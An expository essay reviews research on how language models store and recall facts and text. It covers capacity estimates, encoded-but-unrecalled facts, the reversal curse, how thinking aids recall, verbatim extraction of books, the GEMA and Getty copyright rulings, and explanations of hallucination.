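A model with 8 billion parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers might train such a model on about 7 terabytes of text, which is nearly 2,000 times as much. Text is repetitive and predictable, but even compressed to a tenth of its size, the training data would still be almost 200 times too large. The model therefore can't store a copy of all its training text, and most of the text it produces correctly must depend on patterns that many texts share.

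A model has much more room for facts than for text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits. The estimate is rough, and the weights must also store grammar, other languages and everything else the model learns. Still, lack of space alone would not stop a model from storing the venue of Oasis's first gig, which takes at most about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible clubs.

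The mix of training text is probably a bigger obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture with seven times as much useless text as biographies. With 100 exposures per biography, the models stored only a twentieth as much about the people as they did without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned from the marker which text was worth remembering, and they might similarly learn to give more weight to text that begins with the name of a reliable website.

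### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If obscure facts take up space, a model that knows more of them should be larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The test has 1,400 questions chosen so that reasoning is of little help. Some ask for the year a particular museum or university was founded. Li estimates that a founding year holds about 9 bits of information, because there are roughly 500 plausible years. Other questions ask for the research area of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of their work.

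After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or other faults, Li tested 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are known because their weights are published. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

The estimate for any one model is very rough. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in both directions, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could easily have 310 billion or 3.2 trillion. The interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Scores also fall when a model declines to answer. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of that for Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

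Scores grow only with the logarithm of a network's size, even if capacity grows in proportion to size. Li's explanation is that far more facts appear in only a few texts than in a great many, so a network has to store far more facts to cover slightly more obscure ones.

The design of the test probably also contributes to the straight line. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and gave every level equal weight in the score. Each level corresponds roughly to a step up in model size, so scores should rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of size.

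Two of Li's other results are less affected by this. One concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process each token. The total number of weights in these models predicted their scores better than the number used per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41), as expected if the facts are spread across all the weights.

Li also compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models did not score noticeably higher than older models of the same size, although by one estimate the size needed for a given level of general ability had been halving every three and a half months. Better training methods seem to have improved small models' reasoning much more than their store of obscure facts. But Li did not measure bits directly, and a model that answers a test question wrongly may still hold some information about the fact in its weights.

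### What a bit count can show

When answers follow a rule, a network may need fewer bits than the list of answers contains. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo 113, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round to 0 after 112. The training set had 6,328 problems. By their count, memorising the answers would take about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 weights at the capacity they had measured. The smallest models that solved nearly all the training problems had slightly fewer weights than that. These models also solved nearly all of another 6,328 problems held back from training, so they must have learned a way to work out the answers.

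Somewhat larger models had enough room to memorise the training set, but they too learned to solve new problems without memorising it first, so spare capacity does not always lead to memorisation. Song and Ye suggest that whether a network memorises the examples or learns the rule depends on which it can do faster. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, found that models began to generalise only after they had memorised as much as their capacity allowed.

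No rule can replace storage for arbitrary facts. Suppose that each of 1,000 people was born in one of 1,000 cities, chosen at random. There are $1000^{1000}$ possible lists of birthplaces. If a network always gives its most probable answer, the same weights will always produce the same list. To learn any possible list correctly, the network therefore needs different weights for each one, which requires about 10,000 bits.

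Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general version of this result that allows for errors. They point out that the result applies only to facts drawn at random. For a single fixed list, someone could build the answers into the design of the network, which would then need no weights to store them.

A network that correctly recalls a large number of arbitrary facts must hold information specific to those facts. But this argument applies to the facts as a whole, and the network need not store each one as a separate item.

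Suppose cities are numbered from 0 to 999, and Anna was born in city 412 and Ben in city 700. One system stores 412 and 700. Another stores 412 and 112, the last three digits of the sum of the two city numbers. The second system finds Ben's birthplace by subtracting 412 from 112 and adding 1,000 because the result is negative, which gives 700. Both systems store about 20 bits and give both birthplaces correctly. In the second, however, no single entry contains Ben's birthplace, and damaging the entry for Anna's would make both answers wrong. We therefore can't tell which system is in use by measuring only how many bits it stores and how accurately it answers.

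## Facts that are encoded but not recalled

If a language model names the wrong venue for Oasis's first gig, its weights may contain nothing about the gig, or they may contain the answer in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Tulving made a similar distinction in human memory between available and accessible memories. Calderon and colleagues call the two possibilities "empty shelves" and "lost keys", and they designed a test to distinguish them.

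### A test for encoding and a test for knowledge

They test models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has *encoded* this fact, they give it the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and ask it to continue. These passages are typically about 100 words long and do not contain the answer. In a second version, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model responds eight times to each version and passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right.

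To *know* the fact, a model must pass four questions that come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different words. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to a question $q$, $E$ the set of two encoding tasks and $Q$ the set of four questions, then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q .$$

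Calderon and colleagues asked the four questions both with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They did not allow thinking in the encoding test, because a model could use it to work out the answer from other facts.

They tested 13 models. The table gives the results for four of them, as percentages of all the facts.

| | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
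|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and could not recall was also larger.

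The difficulty with rare facts was mainly in recalling them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the accuracy of the best models more than storage does. But their definitions create part of the gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, and as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect must be smaller.

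GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but passed all four questions, including the two reversed ones, for only about 65%. For about half of the encoded facts it failed on, it therefore missed only reversed questions.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues called a model's failure to use a fact in the reverse of the direction it learned the "reversal curse". In an example from *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't say who Bob's wife is. When Ma, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights only on facts in one direction, it almost never answered the reversed questions correctly. It answered half of them correctly after they changed the training data, so the model's design doesn't make the failure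 unavoidable.

The reversal curse suggests that language models store something more like a one-way link from a key to a value than a database table that can be searched by either column. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one, because they did much better when they could choose from four options. In multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

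That conclusion doesn't follow, because the options include the band's name. Once "Love and Money" is in the prompt, a model can check it using the link from the band to Paterson, without having to recall the band when given Paterson. The result shows that the models store some link between the two, but a link in one direction would be enough to produce it.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. It studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that models answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity the question asks for. The models' internal representations were also consistent with a separate entry for each direction. This fits the earlier finding that editing a model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't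 change its answer about Seattle's landmark. If the directions are stored separately, some of what Calderon and colleagues count as failed recall is really a failure to store the reverse direction, since their encoding test covers only the direct one.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model may also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones without being able to produce the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from a model, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every answer. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

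They calculated the scores in two ways. External scores use the probabilities the model outputs, such as how likely it is to generate the answer or to judge it true. Internal scores come from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. If the internal scores rank answers better than any of the external scores, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

All three models tested had encoded facts that they did not recall. The internal measure of knowledge was higher than the external one by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Similarly, Hopfield's overloaded network could often distinguish stored patterns from new ones even when it could no longer recall any stored pattern. The classifier had learned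 from other questions, so it could not simply have memorised these answers, but it may have learned general signs of a plausible answer, such as a spouse's name that suits the person's nationality.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on 150 invented facts, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers dropped sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually. The models could have learned these facts only from the training sentences, so when they could judge an answer but not produce it, their weights must have held something specific to that fact.

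In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answers with new ones and continued training. The models then produced the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. The link to the old answers seems to have survived the update, much as witnesses in McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiment seem to have kept their memory of the hammer.

The same gap appears in large commercial models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores they proposed and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

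But recognition takes less information than recall. Choosing one club out of 1,000 requires about 10 bits, choosing one out of four requires 2, and a yes-or-no judgement requires 1. A model that had learned only that the club's name starts with B would do well on many multiple-choice questions about it and still fail to name the Boardwalk. It would have an incomplete trace of the fact, rather than no trace (an "empty shelf") or a complete one it can't retrieve (a "lost key").

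Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a task between recognition and recall by giving 16 models the first token of the right answer and letting them finish it. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the improvement did not come just from being given a first token.

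The first token also gives away part of the answer. A model that receives "Board" in a question about a club might complete it as "Boardwalk" just because that is a common word. The cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Sok and colleagues therefore accept that a corrected answer doesn't prove the model had encoded the fact.

A better test compared the start of the right answer with the start of a wrong answer of the same type, when the model had given both starts the same probability. The models continued the right start more confidently, which suggests that they had some information about the answer beyond what the start itself provided. But they could rarely find the right start on their own, because they ranked the wrong one they had already chosen above it.

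Further training can also make facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice results barely changed. The model could answer many of these questions before fine-tuning, so the information must have been in its weights then. The steady multiple-choice results suggest that much of it was still there afterwards.

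*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different weights support the same fact in different tasks. Fine-tuning might therefore damage the weights a model needs for open questions and leave intact those it uses for multiple choice. The model would then have lost one of two copies of the fact, rather than access to a single copy.

### Why thinking helps

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps even with questions that need no chain of reasoning, using three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. They collected 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated how likely a model was to get at least one right answer in a given number of attempts. Thinking raised this probability even for 100 attempts, so it did more than make already likely answers slightly more likely. Questions labelled as complex did not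 benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to be sure.

Thinking may help because each additional token lets the network run its layers again before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 0.206 to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. On EntityQuestions, which uses simpler question templates, accuracy rose from 0.457 to 0.554.

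Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, after which results got worse. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the right year, with either real thinking or long filler.

The filler contains no facts, so the improvement must come from how the model uses its weights and the question. We can't tell from this whether the extra computation finds a stored answer or derives it from other stored information.

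Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the model the rest as context. It did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, even when thinking was switched off. They call this factual priming, after the way one idea makes related ideas easier for people to recall.

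When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model first gave the wrong name. It correctly answered Birendra after receiving a list of facts about the earlier kings that it had generated in its own thinking. With meaningless text in place of the list, it named the seventh king.

The list may have helped by acting as a better cue for a stored link between Birendra and "tenth king", which would be retrieval. Or the model may have followed the order of succession from the ninth king to the next and reconstructed the answer from other facts. Removing statements that give the answer away does not rule out reconstruction.

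Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to write down missing facts that would help a second model answer a question. Both models received some related facts, but not enough to reach the answer. According to a language model that evaluated the results, more than 80% of the added facts could not be derived from those supplied, and more than half had not appeared in response to direct prompting. A model can therefore supply useful facts from its weights that it doesn't give when asked directly.

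Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it writes down may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model use web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking.

| | Right answers when all the facts were true | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate of attempts containing false facts against that of attempts containing only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference, so the effect is smaller than the table suggests. Some of the rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates for true facts would also push the slope below 1.

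Keeping only the attempts in which every stated fact was true would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. False facts would do harm if the model builds its answer from what it has just written, but they could also do harm by directing it to the wrong stored item.

Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking just produces more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right. In models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent, which more varied guessing would not do. But right answers became less consistent in the Gemma models, which think only when prompted to.

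Davidson and colleagues found that increasing the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 hardly changed how often the models answered correctly. They compared different amounts of thinking, whereas the other studies compared thinking with no thinking, so most of the benefit may come from the initial thinking. Another possible explanation is that the scores of old basketball games have few related facts that could prime the models to recall them.

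Training can improve recall, as thinking can. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model rarely produces some right answers, but rewarding it when it does can make it recall them reliably. The paper describes this as better access to knowledge that the model already had. But the reward also provides information about which guess was right. If one answer in 1,000 earns a reward, that reward supplies about 10 bits, enough to identify one answer among 1,000. Better recall on a question used in training is therefore weak evidence that the model had already stored the fact.

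### Does the passage give the answer away?

The figure of 95 to 98% depends on the assumption that a model that can complete the original passage has stored the fact. But when a model fails on a bare question and succeeds with the passage, the passage might have supplied most of the information it needed. In the earlier example, a passage that mentions that the band started in Manchester might cut the possible clubs from 1,000 to eight. The weights would then need to provide only 3 of the 10 bits.

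A long passage can also affect answers in ways unrelated to its content. In their experiments with false statements about capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted roughly 128 tokens of text about plant cells before the question. This raised the share of answers that repeated the false capital from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it in several models from other families.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess. They instructed Gemini-2.5-Pro to reject completions such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Three further checks left 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. But the instructions also require the passage to narrow the possibilities to a single right answer, which makes guessing easier. In one check, "Hot Country Songs" is an example of a suitable answer for a passage about a country singer whose singles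 have charted. A model could easily guess that without having read about the singer, though the final difficulty check might have removed such a case.

They also point out that thinking recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that models had not encoded. If these facts were easy to infer, thinking should have recovered more of them. They acknowledge that inference could also partly explain the low figure, because a model that lacks one fact may lack the related facts needed to infer it.

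The best models leave very few facts unencoded. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. GPT-5-mini allows a better comparison because it failed to encode about 360. Thinking recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the facts the model had encoded but could not recall directly.

The small Gemma model received the same passages as the other models and passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so being able to write fluent English isn't enough to work out most of the answers from the passages. GPT-5 has stored more facts than Gemma but is also much better at inference, so it may still have worked out some of the answers that way.

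A more direct control would use facts that a model cannot have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, but used multiple-choice questions instead of passages. The models correctly answered 70 to 83% of questions about material in their training data and 33 to 44% of questions about events after their training. The questions about later events were only those that the models had failed in all 33 open-ended attempts. Some of the correct choices must have been luck, but the result shows that a model can pick the right answer without having stored it. Applying the encoding test to passages about such events would show how often the passage alone is enough.

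The objection is weaker for some facts than for others. The passage about Love and Money wouldn't lead a model to the name "Bobby Paterson" unless the model had learned something about him. A model that gives his name in most attempts very probably has information specific to that fact, so its recall has specificity. The encoding test doesn't establish determination, because it can't separate what the weights contribute from what the passage contributes. For "Hot Country Songs", the passage might contribute nearly everything.

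## Word-for-word recall as a test case

When a model names a bassist after reading 100 words about his band, it is hard to tell how much of the answer came from the passage. The first few words of a novel reveal far less about the next 300 pages. If a model can reproduce those pages almost word for word from that opening, anyone who thinks models only reconstruct has to explain where the wording came from.

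### How researchers test for extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights hold that text in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the text in its output. Researchers usually observe extraction and infer memorization from it.

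The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how probable the right continuation was:

$$p = \prod_{i=51}^{100} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) .$$

This product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

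They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, moving through each book 10 characters at a time. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, passed the test for only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection. But the results varied widely between books. In the same model, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey.

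They then tried to get the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama, starting with just "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and each new stretch became part of the prompt for the next. The researchers intervened only to insert the next chapter heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was nearly identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also obtained nearly complete books from a commercial model, though most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

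A few words and some chapter headings are enough to identify *Harry Potter* but include very little of its text, so the rest must have come from the weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size can hold about 31 gigabytes, which is ample room for a novel whose text takes up less than a megabyte.

### What predictability can explain

Some of the words in any novel are easy to predict, so a model that recites one must produce part of it from general knowledge of English. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much by comparing training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. Given the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages in its training data and about 1.8% of passages from articles written later. About a quarter of the 10-token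 matches in the training data therefore needed no memorization.

For 50-token outputs, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data after all. For this reason, researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Cooper criticises the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for counting runs of only five words, which could be as ordinary as "two cups on the table".

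For books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired older titles with new ones by the same authors. Once they had removed quotations from earlier works, Llama 3.1 70B gave no 50-token passage in the new books a probability above $10^{-21}$. Suppose it completes a passage of *Harry Potter* half the time. If we use $10^{-21}$ as the reference in the formula for unintended memorization, the model saves

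$$\log_2 0.5 - \log_2 10^{-21} \approx 69$$

bits on that passage. A passage that is unusually easy to predict would need less, but most should need more, since $10^{-21}$ is higher than the probability of even the most predictable passages in the new books. These bits are specific to the text, so a purely general knowledge of English, fantasy novels and boarding schools can't supply them.

The comparison also shows that models store text they would practically never produce. By this measure, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce. The 68.5% figure depends on how well one newer book serves as a comparison, but it is still 55.6% when the required probability is 100,000 times higher. As with the facts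 that Calderon and colleagues studied, ordinary prompts cannot recover much of what the weights encode.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can produce shorter matches in several ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the passages that the Pythia models had memorised into three groups. It counted a passage as memorised if a model produced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. The shares in the table are for the largest model, which has 12 billion weights.

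| | Criterion | Example | Copies of the example in the training data | Share of memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies | A blog's description of itself as "a regular guy's view of life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun" | 52 | 84% |
| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, but the text repeats or counts | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 | 3% |
| Recollection | Fewer copies and no such pattern | A description of Revava, an Israeli settlement | 2 | 13% |

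A model that has learned to count can continue a list of numbers from 190 to 202 even if it has never seen that list. But a reader couldn't work out from the blog's description that "cocktails" comes before "fitness", so the model must have learned that order from copies of the text. Both passages pass the same test for word-for-word recall, and the outputs alone don't show whether the model retrieved or reconstructed them.

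To test whether the groups were useful, Prashanth and colleagues used them to predict which passages a language model would memorise. The predictions relied on features such as the number of copies, the rarity of the words and how predictable the text was. Using a separate statistical model for each group worked better overall than using a single model for all passages, and better than using a different three-way split found by automated search. It worked less well on recollection, where too many of the passages it predicted to be memorised were not.

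In the recitation and recollection groups, surprising prompts made memorization more likely. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation, so it works as a unique index to that text. In an associative memory, such a prompt would be a key that overlaps little with other keys. Surprising prompts did not make memorization more likely in the reconstruction group, as one would expect if the model is continuing a pattern rather than retrieving a particular text.

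The recollection group is less convincing. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's group from the language model's attention weights. With unmemorised text as a fourth group, the networks scored only 64.7% on the hardest group. They scored 89.0% with just three groups: unmemorised text, memorised text that the model could largely guess from the prompt, and other memorised text. Fewer groups make the task easier, but the three-group version still scored higher than every four-group version after a correction for this.

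Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism. Some passages that seem rare may not be. One example of recollection is a passage from the Gospel of Luke with four exact copies in the data, but training data from the internet surely includes other translations of it. Still, attention weights might not show a difference in the MLP layers.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed passages from the training data and retrained a model from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. When they also removed partial matches, this fell to about 1%. Many of the passages the model still completed had near-copies or overlapping fragments in the data, and others were simple patterns such as counting. Cooper,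 Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-copy is effectively training text, so completing it is no evidence against memorization. That seems right for the near-copies, but the model can complete a counting sequence by storing only the rule.

### Producing a passage one token at a time

A defender of pure reconstruction could reply that a language model outputs only probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, and the process repeats. On this view, *Harry Potter* is not stored as a whole anywhere, and the model generates each word anew.

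No string of text sits in the weights, but the order in which a system produces something tells us little about what it has stored. A singer who knows a song by heart still performs it one note at a time, and may have to go back to the start of a verse to find a line. A program that unpacks a compressed file may write out the text piece by piece, using what it has already written to work out what comes next, but we don't conclude from this that the file lacks the text.

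Next-token probabilities can also specify a whole passage. If the weights make B almost certain after A, C after AB, and D after ABC, they specify ABCD even though each step predicts only one letter. Nguyen and colleagues studied transformers that could only have memorised their random sequences, and these also predicted one digit at a time.

Producing text in sequence affects how a model accesses what it has stored. In the *Harry Potter* experiment, the prompt never held more than 3,000 tokens. Once the opening words had dropped out, it contained only the model's own output and the inserted headings, so each stretch of text served as the cue for the next. The weights may therefore store the book as a very large number of overlapping links rather than as one item selected by its first line. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, which fits this explanation, though it may just have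 learned that texts often end there.

Dentan and colleagues describe earlier research that supports the same conclusion, in which certain words in the prompt trigger particular words later in the passage and the model fills the gaps using its general ability with language. If so, even exact recall has less than full determination, because general regularities supply some of the words. It still has specificity and persistence, which are enough to show that the model holds more of the book than general tendencies.

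Researchers disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a text word for word contains a copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues say in a footnote that "memorized" does not imply that a model contains its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve whichever part they chose. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues quote an earlier argument that text a model outputs must be encoded in its parameters, because it could not be anywhere else. The two statements are compatible, since a model can encode some of its training texts without making all of them retrievable. In a copyright case, however, a court may have to decide whether the encoded text is a copy.

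### Two courts, two answers

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers. The London case, the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in.

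Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", as quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Both sides agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, so the judge did not have to settle a dispute about what they held.

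The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the Regional Court found that both the text memorised in a model and the text in its outputs can be infringing copies. They cite the case as one where simple prompts were enough to extract the lyrics.

The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six compositions. The court held that a model copies a work if someone can extract the original from it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

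The courts were answering different legal questions. The London court had to decide whether a model trained abroad was an infringing copy when it entered the UK, and the Munich court had to decide whether memorising a work in a model is itself an act of reproduction. The facts also differed. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had output, while the parties in London agreed that the model did not store the works.

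The JPEG comparison is a good answer to the objection that weights hold no literal text. But a model's ability to output a text isn't enough to show that the text is stored in its weights. A chatbot given the first line of *Harry Potter* and asked to repeat it will do so whether or not it has memorised the book. Inferring storage requires a long enough match, a prompt that doesn't supply the text, and a comparison with text the model has never seen. Each work also has to be tested separately. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, but they found almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* in it.

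Neither November 2025 ruling is necessarily final. The OpenAI decision was under appeal in January 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

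## What each account says about hallucination

A language model can recite a novel only if its weights hold most of the wording. But many models will answer a question even when their weights hold nothing that answers it. A false answer of this kind, which the model presents as fact, is called a hallucination, and it reads just like a recalled answer.

*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) argues that hallucinations are a by-product of the models' design and not accidental glitches. *Just noise in the neurons* compares them to a regression model that misses the correct value. One can take this view further, in an argument with three steps:

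1. All recall in a language model is reconstruction.
2. True and false answers therefore come from the same process.
3. So nobody can separate hallucination from recall.

### The same-process argument

Step 1 is too strong. Models have recalled random digits and nearly all of a novel, which they could not have worked out from general patterns. The weaker claim that *most* recall is reconstruction may be true, but it supports a conclusion only about most recall.

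Step 2 is true in the sense that every answer passes through the same layers and the same softmax. In the linear associator, the same multiplication returns the right club when the bands' keys overlap little and the wrong club when they overlap a lot. But retrieval can also produce both right and wrong answers by the same process. If someone mistypes the Oasis row of a database, the query that returns the right club for every other band will return the wrong one for Oasis.

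Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A database runs the same query whether or not it has a row for a band, but it returns an empty result when there is no row, so the program can report that it found nothing. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have anything like an empty result.

"Separate" can also mean two things here. Something inside the model might differ between true and false answers, or developers might be able to reduce false answers without losing true ones. The evidence suggests that both are partly possible.

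### Four explanations of one wrong answer

Suppose a model's training text mentions Ada Merrin, an invented Scottish bridge engineer who was born in Wick in 1911 and studied in Zurich. The text also mentions Ada Merrick, an invented ship designer from Dundee. The model could get Merrin's birthplace wrong for several reasons.

| Explanation | What the weights hold | Likely answer | What would give it away |
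|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Nothing about her birthplace | Glasgow, or another large Scottish city | The answer varies between attempts, and the model can't pick out "Wick" from a list of similar towns |
| Interference | Her birthplace, mixed with Merrick's | Dundee | The answer is true of someone similar and stays the same between attempts |
| Failed access | Her birthplace, in a form the question doesn't retrieve | Glasgow | The model says "Wick" after thinking, or with a better cue |
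| Failure to abstain | Any of the above | Any of the above | The model says it doesn't know when wrong answers carry a penalty |

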